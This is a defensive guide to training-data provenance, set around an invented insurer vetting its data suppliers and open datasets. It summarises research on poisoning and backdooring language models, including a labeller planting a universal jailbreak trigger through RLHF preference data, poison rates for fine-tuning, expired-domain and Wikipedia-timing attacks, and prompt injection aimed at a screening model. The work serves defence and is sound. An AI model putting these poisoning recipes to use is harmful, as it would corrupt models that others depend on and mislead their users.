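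MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata and that large repositories, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, embed it. The total doesn't show how many of these records are accurate or contain any provenance. According to the specification, a repository can infer the metadata from existing documentation such as a data card. A record made this way is unlikely to be more complete than that documentation, and the repository may have created it without consulting the dataset's maker.

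A correct record can also fail to show the buyer who wrote the data. In one of the specification's examples, a file comes from an October 2023 web crawl, and the record attributes it to the Common Crawl Foundation, which collects web pages in bulk. The attribution identifies the collector but not the people who controlled the crawled websites, any of whom could have written part of the data.

Simple mistakes also go unnoticed. The specification's opening example lists hashes for two files in a field labelled "sha256", but each is 32 characters long, half the length of a SHA-256 hash. MD5, an older method, produces hashes of that length, so perhaps someone pasted the wrong kind. The mistake does no harm in a manual. But if it were in a real record, a program that compared those hashes with the SHA-256 hashes of the downloaded files would reject both files, while a reviewer who only looked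 for empty fields would accept them.

The NSA guidance treats missing metadata as a security risk in itself and warns that an attacker could also endanger the system by changing the metadata. It recommends checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training. Some consistency checks take almost no effort, such as recomputing the hashes, counting the examples and adding up the batches. The insurer can also compare dates. If a supplier's record shows that labelling ended in March but a claim describes a storm in April, something is wrong with the record or the file.

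The guidance also suggests filling gaps from reference data and trusted third parties. This is reasonable for a missing date but risky for a missing author, since people can soon mistake a plausible guess for a fact. The insurer should record whether its own staff checked each entry, the supplier stated it, or its basis is unknown.

### Supplier A's record

The insurer's first complete entry might look like this, with invented details.

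| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Household claims, version 2, 60,000 examples | Insurer counted them |
| Owner | Claims data manager at the insurer | Insurer's appointment |
| Hash and signature | Both match A's published values | Insurer checked |
| Batch 1 | 38,000 examples by A's freelancers, January to June 2025, with a labeller's code for each | A's statement; codes present in the file |
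| Batch 2 | 9,000 examples that came with a business A bought in 2023; original source unknown | A's statement |
| Batch 3 | 13,000 variants that a language model wrote in July 2025 from batches 1 and 2; model version known, starting examples not recorded | A's statement |
| Who could write to it | Freelancers, to their own work; six engineers at A, to everything; two engineers at the insurer | A's statement for its own staff; insurer's access list |
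| Write access to batch 2 before 2023 | Unknown | No record |
| Changes after delivery | Dates reformatted by script; repeating the script gives the same hash | Insurer checked |
| Models trained on it | One pilot assistant, not in service | Training log |

The insurer doesn't know who had a chance to poison the 9,000 examples in batch 2, and 90 poisoned examples, 1% of that number, were enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. A's valid signature doesn't help, because any tampering could have happened long before A signed the file. The gap in the records isn't evidence of an attack, since companies lose paperwork when they merge, and A disclosed the problem.

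When a source is unknown, the owner should act the same day. The owner marks batch 2 as unresolved and keeps it out of the next training run, but leaves any lasting decision to whoever approves data. The owner also marks the pilot assistant so that nobody deploys it by mistake. Then the insurer asks A for the 2023 purchase agreement, the original files with their dates, and the name of anyone still at A who worked for the old business. Meanwhile, an engineer checks batch 2 for near-duplicates of text in the other four deliveries and in public datasets of insurance text. A close match with a public dataset would suggest a probable origin. If A can't explain the batch by an agreed date, the insurer should trust it no more than text from the open web.

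Batch 3 has to wait as well, since some of its variants derive from batch 2. A model that rewrites a poisoned claim may drop the trigger, or it may copy the trigger into several new claims and so increase the number of poisoned examples. Holding batches 2 and 3 sets aside 22,000 examples and leaves 78,000 from all five suppliers. If the model drew evenly on the 47,000 examples in batches 1 and 2, only about 2,500 of its variants come from the unknown source. The other 10,500 would be no more doubtful than batch 1, but A can't show which ones they are without a record of the starting examples.

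## Vetting a supplier before buying

The insurer learned about the 9,000 untraceable examples in A's delivery after it had bought them. It could have asked beforehand, when A still wanted the contract and the insurer could have excluded batch 2. The checks a buyer makes on a company before committing to it are called due diligence.

Sherman recommends "Know Your Supplier", which borrows from the checks that banks make on their customers. A supplier may poison data deliberately, or its security may be so poor that an outsider can. The buyer guards against deliberate poisoning by checking who owns the company, where it is incorporated, and whether there is any sign that it is a criminal front or open to a foreign government's influence. To guard against poor security, the buyer asks for independent audits, gives each new supplier a trial period and reviews all suppliers every quarter.

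An ordinary security audit mostly covers access controls and encryption, which don't protect against data that was already poisoned when the supplier received it. Sherman therefore suggests asking new suppliers to attest to their specific measures against poisoning, such as filtering, and noting which organisations never mention poisoning in their security plans.

Ownership checks are more likely to reveal a shell company than a dishonest labeller. A's directors could pass all of them while a freelancer they have never met changes replies. The checks are still cheap enough to do first, and a company that hides its owners is unlikely to be open about its labellers. Sherman acknowledges that opaque companies and unclear chains of custody make all this harder. He notes that software vendors often refuse to list their contractors too, and that their customers use audits and continuous monitoring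 to reduce the risk.

### Questions for the supplier

The buyer should begin by getting the supplier's registration number, the names of its owners and a list of every subcontractor that will handle the data, because the firm on the invoice may not be the one doing the work. Ownership can also change quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, has bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed. After such a purchase, customers should ask whether the supplier will start selling them data that the other company collected, as happened with A's batch 2.

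Next, the supplier explains how it collected each batch, including any that it bought or inherited. An honest answer will often have gaps, so if a supplier claims complete records for 60,000 examples, the claim may be true, but it may also mean that the supplier never checked.

The buyer then asks the supplier who can change a training example and how the system logs the change. The supplier can demonstrate the logging in ten minutes. An employee changes one comma in a test file while the buyer watches for the log entry, and then an administrator tries to delete that entry.

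The supplier should also describe its past security incidents. "None" is a weak answer from a company that had no means of detecting one.

Finally, the buyer asks for evidence. It picks 20 examples at random from a sample delivery, and the supplier has a few days to show who wrote each one, who labelled it and what changed afterwards. The test works only if the buyer picks the examples. Batch 2, which was untraceable, made up 15 per cent of A's delivery. Twenty random picks would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one untraceable example, so the test would very probably have exposed the problem before the sale.

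| Question | A good answer | An answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will sign, who owns it, and who else will handle the data? | Registration number, named owners, and each subcontractor with its task | Subcontractors' names are confidential, even from an auditor |
| How did you collect each batch? | Dates, methods and upstream sources, with gaps marked | "A variety of sources" |
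| Who can change an example, and what logs the change? | Named people with their own logins, and a log that administrators can't edit | A shared password, or no log |
| What incidents have you had? | A dated account, including how staff checked customers' files for changes | A refusal, or silence about an incident already in the news |
| Can you show us the records for examples we choose? | Records for nearly all of them, and an explanation for the rest | Only a certificate or a signed statement |

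An answer in the last column does not have to rule a supplier out permanently. A small firm may use a shared password because no customer has objected, and it can issue separate logins in an afternoon. If the fault affects only one batch, the buyer can leave that batch out.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor's customers had to ask about a breach that the company confirmed in April 2026 (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). A hacking group, TeamPCP, had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from companies that installed it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database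 records, and published samples.

The breach of Mercor, a training-data company, is confirmed, but no poisoning has been documented so far, and the size of the theft is the hackers' own claim. According to Nolan, reports that the thieves had reached customers' datasets are unconfirmed. Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the main danger as theft that exposes AI developers' training methods. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests the breach "could have compromised data integrity", but offers no evidence that anyone altered an example.

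A stolen password that lets an intruder copy a supplier's files may also let the intruder change them, and the stolen examples show what a planted one would have to look like to blend in. To rule out changes, the supplier can compare its files with hashes that it stored somewhere else before the break-in. Customers can do the same with deliveries they received earlier. A supplier with no earlier hashes can't show that its data is unchanged, though it may believe so.

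A questionnaire probably wouldn't have predicted the breach. LiteLLM is a popular tool, and Nolan reports that the malicious code was removed within hours of its discovery. A buyer could learn more by asking how long the supplier would need to find every machine that had installed a compromised version of a library.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, a Meta spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Dina reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers and Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double its previous one. The insurer would find it harder to leave A than Meta did to leave Mercor, because A supplies 60 per cent of the insurer's examples.

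### What one dishonest labeller can do

Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the Wall Street Journal. No customer can vet that many people, and a single contractor may be able to poison the data.

The most detailed experiment on this danger concerns preference data, which labellers produce by reading two answers to the same request and marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) examined what a labeller could achieve by writing harmful requests that end in a trigger and marking the more harmful answer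 as the better one.

They simulated this labeller by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, then trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it. With 212 altered comparisons, or 0.5 per cent, the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safe answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present, so it favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy held up even when a tenth of the data was poisoned. Altering random conversations worked about as well as altering only the most harmful ones, so the labeller didn't need any skill in choosing examples. Every trigger they tried worked on the reward model, including strings of random characters. Random strings did badly in *Malice in Agentland*, though that study trained agents directly on examples.

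Getting the backdoor into the finished assistant was much harder and required poisoning about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. In the last stage of RLHF the assistant writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the labeller has no direct control over either. Even so, a labeller who handles 100 comparisons a day would reach 2,100 in about a month of work. Fewer were enough when the researchers repeated the training more times or limited the attack to one topic, which might be all a fraudster needs. The researchers also assumed that the developer reuses the labeller's requests in the last stage. A developer that wrote new ones would presumably be harder to attack.

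Other studies differ widely on how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that 1,000 poisoned comparisons in one public dataset, and 2,000 in another, were enough to plant a backdoor that made a reward model favour mentions of a chosen name. For an insurer, that name could be a repair firm. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which 0.5 per cent was enough under direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. That fits the idea that the extra stage in RLHF offers some protection. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent for earlier work. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them.

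Many labellers can't write requests. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a labeller who can change only which of two answers is marked as better. The paper also presents a method for getting the same effect with fewer changed labels, so estimates based on attacks without this optimisation may overstate how many an attacker needs.

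The insurer buys written replies rather than comparisons between replies, so the fine-tuning results (50 to 90 examples) are a closer guide to its risk than the RLHF results. The RLHF results matter more for its base model, and for the insurer if it later pays people to rank the assistant's drafts.

### Controls on labellers

A supplier can check identity documents when a freelancer signs up, hold a short video call, and make sure the name on the bank account matches. These checks make it harder for one person to run five accounts and give investigators a name, though they don't prove that the person is honest. They also put freelancers' privacy at risk, as Mercor's case also shows. PYMNTS reports at least seven class actions, which allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots. Mercor disputes the claims. The insurer doesn't need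 such material and should ask only for labellers' codes.

Subcontracting can make those codes meaningless. If A passes work to an agency, and the agency passes it to a team leader whose six relatives share a login, "labeller 48" could be any of them. The buyer should ask whether each code belongs to one person, whether anyone checked that person's identity, and which company did so.

Known-answer tasks are examples whose correct answers the supplier already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. They are good at detecting carelessness. A labeller who gets one answer in ten wrong will fail at least one of 50 such tasks more than 99 per cent of the time. But someone planting a backdoor will pass all 50, because none contains the trigger. The tasks can help detect a targeted error, such as approving every claim that involves one repair firm, only if some of them mention that firm.

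Independent duplicate labelling is a better check. The system picks a second person at random to handle the same claim without seeing the first reply. Two honest replies will differ in wording, so the supplier compares the decisions, such as "pay" or "ask for photographs". Suppose A used 400 freelancers for the 38,000 examples in batch 1, about 95 each, and duplicated a tenth of the work. If honest people disagree on 5 per cent of claims, A would see around 190 disagreements, too many to treat each one as an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for such noise in preference labels, including difficult tasks, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between labellers. Sorting the disagreements by labeller helps, because an honest freelancer would have perhaps one in about ten duplicated replies, while someone who poisoned 90 of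 95 replies would have about nine.

Duplicating everything costs twice as much but also protects against small groups of attackers. If attackers held ten of the 400 accounts, they could poison 950 replies, but another attacker would give the second reply for only about 21 of them. Duplicate labelling does not detect clean-label attacks, where the reply is correct and both people rightly agree on it.

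A supplier can also have different people write the claims and the replies. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr altered, the same person wrote each request and ranked the answers, and they suggest dividing those two tasks. If the work is divided, a freelancer who plants a trigger in 95 claims cannot control the replies. Honest colleagues would answer those claims properly, and the model would learn from their replies that the trigger means nothing. Dividing the work helps less against a labeller who exploits something that honest claims already contain, such as a repair firm's name.

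A limit on how many replies each freelancer can write works only if it is low. A's freelancers wrote an average of 95 replies each, so many of them could have written 90 poisoned replies alone. A limit of 50 would force an attacker to recruit an accomplice or open a second account, but A would need at least 760 freelancers to produce batch 1, which means more identities to check. The insurer also can't tell whether the same freelancer works for both A and D, because each supplier uses its own codes.

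The argument for these controls relies more on arithmetic than on trials. *SAFER* notes that most studies of poisoned preference data demonstrate the weakness, and few look for ways to detect or correct it.

### Examples that a model wrote

A supplier that generates examples with a language model uses a few engineers instead of hundreds of labellers. The engineers' identities are easier to check, but each engineer has far more control over the data. Their instructions to the model shape every example it writes, so anyone who can edit those instructions can change the whole batch by adding one sentence. The buyer should ask for the instructions and their edit history.

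It should also ask for the model's exact version and where the supplier obtained it. A model from a public download site may carry a backdoor, and models can pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless.

Then there are the starting examples. A good supplier links every variant to its original, which A failed to do for batch 3.

The buyer needs to know who or what rejected examples during filtering, how many were rejected, and why. A supplier that rejected nothing probably didn't filter. If the model that wrote the examples also checked them, it may have missed the same fault twice. A different model can also miss faults. In *Malice in Agentland*, contaminated recordings passed two rounds of such checks. The supplier should keep the rejected examples, because an odd phrase that recurs among them could be an early sign of an attack.

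The buyer should stop the purchase if the supplier can't name the model it used, or if its staff used whichever chatbot they preferred. Freelancers may also use a chatbot without permission, pasting in claims and submitting the output. The labeller's code then identifies someone who didn't write the reply, so the buyer should ask what rules the supplier has on chatbot use and how it enforces them.

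### Rating suppliers A and E

Vetting takes time, so buyers often fully vet only the suppliers with the largest contracts. If the insurer pays every supplier the same price per example, A's contract is worth 30 times E's, and E might get only a credit check. But an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples in either supplier's delivery.

A better rating depends on how many people could each alter 90 examples on their own, how many examples can be traced to a person, how the assistant uses what it learns from the examples, and how easily the insurer could manage without the supplier. In the table, 1 is low risk and 3 is high. The details are invented, like the rest of the case. Supplier E is a firm of three former fraud investigators, and its examples teach the assistant which claims to refer for investigation.

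| Factor | Supplier A | Supplier E |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 3: six engineers and many freelancers | 2: three people, one shared login |
| Traceability | 2: 38,000 of 60,000 examples lead to a labeller | 3: none carries an author's code |
| Use in the model | 2: household claims, which a handler reviews before payment | 3: decides which claims an investigator sees |
| Replaceability | 2: other firms sell similar data, after a delay of months | 3: the insurer has found no other firm |
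| Total | 9 | 11 |

E comes out as the greater risk, even though the insurer spends only a thirtieth as much on it as on the other supplier. A fraudster would also most want to tamper with E's data, because a model that has learned to let certain claims through never refers them to a human investigator. The insurer can't replace E, so its managers will be tempted to accept poor answers from E.

The totals are rough. Someone else might score A's replaceability as 3, and a good score can offset a bad one in the total. The insurer should therefore act on each score of 3 separately. E can issue three logins and put an author's code on new examples at almost no cost. The insurer can't rely on E's records for the 2,000 existing examples, so it will have to read every one, which takes about 100 hours at three minutes each.

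A's problems cost more to fix. Buying only batch 1 would lower its traceability score to 1. Limiting each freelancer to 50 replies would leave only the six engineers able to alter 90 examples alone, which might justify a 2 for access. With both fixes, A's total would be 7. A's score for use would rise from 2 to 3, even with no change at A, if the insurer later let the assistant settle small household claims without a handler, so the insurer should vet A again before allowing this.

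## Using open and web-collected data without a supplier to hold responsible

With A's batches 2 and 3 on hold, the insurer is 22,000 examples short. An engineer suggests filling the gap with free data from Wikipedia's articles on insurance and building repairs, and from a public dataset of household questions and answers taken from web forums. Nobody would be obliged to answer the insurer's questions about this data. The forum dataset has thousands of authors writing under invented names, and whoever compiled it probably knows no more about them than the insurer does.

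### What the user of an open dataset can demand

Users of an open dataset can demand little from its publisher when something goes wrong. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, publishes LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion web addresses of images with their captions. In December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) writes that it heard about the report from the press a day before publication. It withdrew the dataset, urged users in a notice to delete or clean their copies, and released a cleaned version eight months later. That may be a reasonable pace for an organisation with limited resources, but a company relying on the dataset had no right to a direct warning, a deadline or compensation.

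LAION released the cleaned version under the Apache 2.0 licence. Section 7 provides the work "as is", without warranties of any kind unless the law requires them or the parties agree otherwise in writing, and makes the user alone responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable. Section 8 excludes most claims for damages. The licence comes only from LAION, which compiled the list, and the owners of the websites that hold the images have promised the user nothing.

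### Buying the address behind a listed image

Curators often publish web addresses instead of images because they lack the storage, or because copyright or privacy rules prevent them from distributing copies. Each user then downloads the images, perhaps years after the curator saw them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits this delay split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. Website owners sometimes stop paying for their domain names, and an attacker can then buy one and choose what it serves without having to break into anything.

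In 2022 the researchers checked ten datasets and found that between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains, with the oldest datasets generally worst affected. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, for $60 a year (about 40,000 images). For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had expired in the meantime.

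To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, returning only an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of such poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, left the captions alone and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60 per cent of cases. In a second experiment, they got a chosen image classed as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

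These prices and percentages are historical, so a buyer would have to check today's domains. Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks and found none. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain had changed hands and changed its images, but its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect, so the researchers sampled a few thousand domains. None looked malicious, though a sample can't rule out an attack elsewhere in the dataset.

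### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers remove a lot of vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia's operator, Wikimedia, publishes on a schedule. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the website five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning. The program copied articles in a fixed order, and the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

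Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing records that 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot of English Wikipedia. The NSA guidance overstates this as an ability to poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which would require an attacker to edit every article. The researchers say that limits on editing and bans on offenders would probably prevent this. At a success rate of 6.5 per cent, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, and volunteers would probably notice a campaign of that size. However, an attacker might have more success than the estimate suggests, because it allows only one attempt per article and some articles have few people watching them. Smaller editions of Wikipedia can also be easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 had a higher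 estimated rate than English.

### What the maintainers have changed

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes of the image files. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the download requests they had logged. The program still checks hashes only if the user turns that option on, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Three large web datasets released after the first version of the researchers' paper had no such hashes.

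Users should also check which kind of hash they have. Carlini and colleagues describe the new hashes as SHA-256, while LAION mentions MD5 hashes for LAION-5B. Cryptographers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who had supplied the original image could have a matching replacement ready.

Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to publish its snapshots monthly instead of twice a month and to move to a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. Poisoning was apparently not the reason. The entry describes the new files as more stable, and a related one, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives guaranteed service levels as a reason for the move. Monthly publication gives an attacker half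 as many opportunities, but one may be enough. Until Wikimedia confirms that it randomises the copying order or holds snapshots for review, a buyer should assume it does neither.

Some regular users found out about the new schedule when the snapshot due on 20 January didn't start. A developer agreed that the team should have announced the change first. A paying customer could have put a notice period in the contract.

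### Checks that can replace a contract

A user can check images against the curator's hashes to catch any that a domain's new owner has replaced, but harmless changes also fail the check. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of the 3.3-million-image dataset from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals' hashes, so a user who kept only matching images would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. Websites had probably resized or compressed many of the mismatched images. Perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking images similar codes, would accept more of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass. The insurer would have the same difficulty with forum pages, where one redesign of the site changes every file. Hashing only the text of each post would avoid most of these mismatches.

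Like a supplier's signature, a curator's hash gives no protection if the data was altered before the hash was computed. LAION-5B used web data collected up to September 2022, and LAION computed the hashes in early 2023, so a domain could have changed owners in between. Illegal images also passed LAION's filters and went into the hashed set, and a user who checked them would have found that their hashes matched. LAION did use the hashes to clean up the dataset, comparing them with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links without opening any images. The insurer has no comparable list of known poisoned examples.

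A fixed internal copy with the insurer's own hashes protects against later changes on the web. But it also preserves anything that was wrong on the day of the download, and the curator's later corrections won't reach it automatically. LAION, for example, asked people with old copies to delete anything that wasn't on its cleaned list, so somebody at the insurer has to follow the curator's announcements. The copyright and privacy rules that stopped the curator from distributing the content may also limit what the insurer can store.

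Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to protect Wikipedia snapshots from malicious edits made just before an article is copied. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit live for much longer. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Only Wikimedia can make these changes, but the insurer can get a similar benefit by using a month-old snapshot and leaving out passages that volunteers removed soon after it was taken. An engineer can identify these passages because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. Subtle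 falsehoods that volunteers accept would still get through.

Data from a general web crawl has neither an original version to hash nor moderators to correct it. For such data, the NSA guidance recommends relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. The guidance takes this idea from Carlini and colleagues, who suggested it without testing it and left the details to future work. Consensus should work for simple facts, such as what a policy excess is, but not for forum answers, because a strict rule would discard a good answer that appears in only one place. It also fails if the sites copy from each other or have the same owner, so counting domain names isn't enough.

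### Propaganda and protest

A publisher like the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, could get around a check that counts domain names. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites.

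These findings are good evidence that the network publishes such material and that chatbots retrieve it, but much weaker evidence that it has changed what any model learned in training. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and cite the pages they find, which doesn't change the model's parameters. The company running the chatbot can stop this by blocking the websites, but that wouldn't undo the effect of any propaganda already used in training. To test for an effect on training, researchers could turn off web search, ask about a false claim that appears only on the network's sites, and check whether newer models repeat it while models trained before its publication do not. ExecutiveGov's account of the two studies includes no such test.

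Some people try to poison models as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by filling the web with misleading or corrupted material. Some supporters hope to discourage companies from collecting creative work without permission. Artists have also taken up Nightshade, a tool that alters images in ways people barely notice but that make it harder for models to learn from them. The article is evidence of what these people intend and are prepared to publish, but it reports no measured effect on a commercial model. It also notes that large AI companies filter their data, while systems in places such as hospitals and banks often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. An insurer that copied a web forum without filtering it would be in that position, and poisoned posts might harm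 its model more than they harmed ChatGPT.

### When to use, restrict or refuse an open dataset

The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't carry out the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some sort of "trust infrastructure" exists. Few organisations could do these checks thoroughly, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes fully vetting public datasets as impractical for any single organisation. The developer of the insurer's base model has almost certainly used crawled text already, so the insurer can't avoid it altogether, but it can keep crawled text out of its own fine-tuning.

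For smaller open datasets, the insurer could use this rule:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use | The insurer has a fixed copy that matches the curator's hashes, knows who the curator is, and has had staff read every example that will go into training |
| Restrict to experiments | The copy is fixed and the hashes match, but there is too much data to read |
| Refuse | The dataset is a list of live addresses without hashes, or a web crawl that the insurer can't check |

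The restriction has to apply to whole models, because one model learns from the data for both plumbing questions and payment decisions. Even if unread forum data were allowed only for plumbing questions, a backdoor in an answer about boilers could affect any claim that contained the trigger. A model trained on restricted data should therefore never go into service or serve as the starting point for one that will. The insurer's trusted-source catalogue should record that condition beside the dataset.

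The forum dataset is a list of addresses without hashes, so the insurer refuses it. Even with hashes, staff would need 1,100 hours to read 22,000 examples at three minutes each. The engineer could instead pick 400 of the Wikipedia articles from an old snapshot, check the file against Wikimedia's published hash and remove the passages that volunteers later deleted. Two colleagues could then read the rest in a week or two. The articles would teach the assistant what a stopcock is, but not how to answer a tenant whose ceiling is leaking, so the insurer would still have to buy the missing replies or pay its own claims handlers to write them.

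## Testing a delivery before it is used

Whether the insurer buys the missing replies or pays its own staff to write them, it has to put the files through an acceptance test, which is a set of checks that a delivery must pass before the buyer trains a model on it. The insurer had no such test when its five deliveries arrived, so it now runs all five through one, including the two batches from A that are on hold. Staff isolate the files, check them against the supplier's list, scan for malicious code, compare the delivery with earlier ones, read a sample, run filters and train a small trial model. Then a manager accepts or rejects the delivery. The early steps take little effort, and a delivery that fails one of them doesn't need the more demanding ones.

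### Isolation, the manifest and malicious code

A new delivery goes onto a machine with no connection to the insurer's training system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining data on dedicated systems in this way and moving it out only after verifying a base level of security. The insurer can add a rule that whoever tests a delivery can't also release it, so that one careless or dishonest employee can't skip the test.

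Next, a program checks the delivery against its manifest, a signed list of the files and their hashes. The program verifies the signature, recomputes every hash and looks for missing files. It also looks for extra files, which the supplier hasn't vouched for. Then it counts the examples, which should total 60,000 for A. The NSA guidance recommends that the buyer also sign the dataset when taking it in. That signature lets the insurer prove later which files it tested, even if A has since replaced the version on its server.

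Some file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this danger for saved models, and a dataset can pose the same danger if it comes with a loading script or in a format that stores program objects. Scanning helps, but the Centre also cites 2025 research in which people repeatedly uploaded malicious model files to popular sharing sites and the sites' security checks didn't flag them. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by accepting only plain text formats and refusing any dataset that has to run code to load. It still needs to scan photographs and invoices attached to claims.

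Plain text can also be a risk if the insurer screens it with a language model, because an example might contain an instruction to rate it as harmless. The Centre lists such hidden instructions, known as indirect prompt injection, among the uses of poisoned data. The screening model should therefore have no access to tools or the network, and the program that runs it should accept only a score from it.

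### Comparing a delivery with earlier ones

A's second delivery of household claims should look much like its first. An engineer can compare the length of the replies, the share that recommend payment, the repair firms they name and how often each phrase occurs. Suppose one phrase appears in 3 examples in the first delivery and 250 in the second. The engineer then checks the decisions in those 250. If 240 of them recommend payment, when A's replies usually do so in 40 per cent of claims, the insurer should find out why before using the delivery.

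A repeated phrase may have an innocent explanation, such as a storm that led to many similar claims, many of them valid. The comparison also misses poison that was already in the earlier delivery. For a first delivery, the insurer can use its own archive of claims that its staff handled before it bought any data, because no supplier has touched it.

An attacker can make a trigger from ordinary words, so the engineer should list every phrase that is noticeably more common in one supplier's data, even if it looks harmless. The engineer can use the list again when testing a trial model.

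### How many examples to read

Reviewers can't read everything. At three minutes each, A's 60,000 examples would take 3,000 hours. The number they need to read depends on the share of examples that an attacker has poisoned, p. One example picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random picks are all clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is

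1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 per cent chance, the insurer needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). With 250 poisoned examples in A's delivery, p is 250 ÷ 60,000, or about 0.0042, and n is 718. With 250 in E's delivery, p is 0.125 and n is only 23. (The formula allows the same example to come up twice. If reviewers never read one twice, they need slightly fewer.)

Sampling detects poisoning only if the reviewer recognises a poisoned example in the sample. If reviewers recognise only one in ten poisoned examples, p in the formula becomes p/10, and they have to read about ten times as many examples.

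| Poisoned examples in the delivery | Share that reviewers recognise | Examples to read from A | Examples to read from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | All | 718 | 23 |
| 250 | One in ten | 7,189 | 239 |
| 90 | All | 1,996 | 66 |
| 90 | One in ten | 19,971 | 665 |

For A, this is the difference between 36 hours of reading and about 1,000.

There is some evidence for a figure as low as one in ten. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. Those attackers had designed their changes to be invisible, and a wrong decision in a claim is presumably easier to see. A backdoor in text is hard to notice for a different reason. A single claim with an unusual phrase and a generous reply looks only slightly odd, and a reviewer can see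 the pattern only when several such claims appear together.

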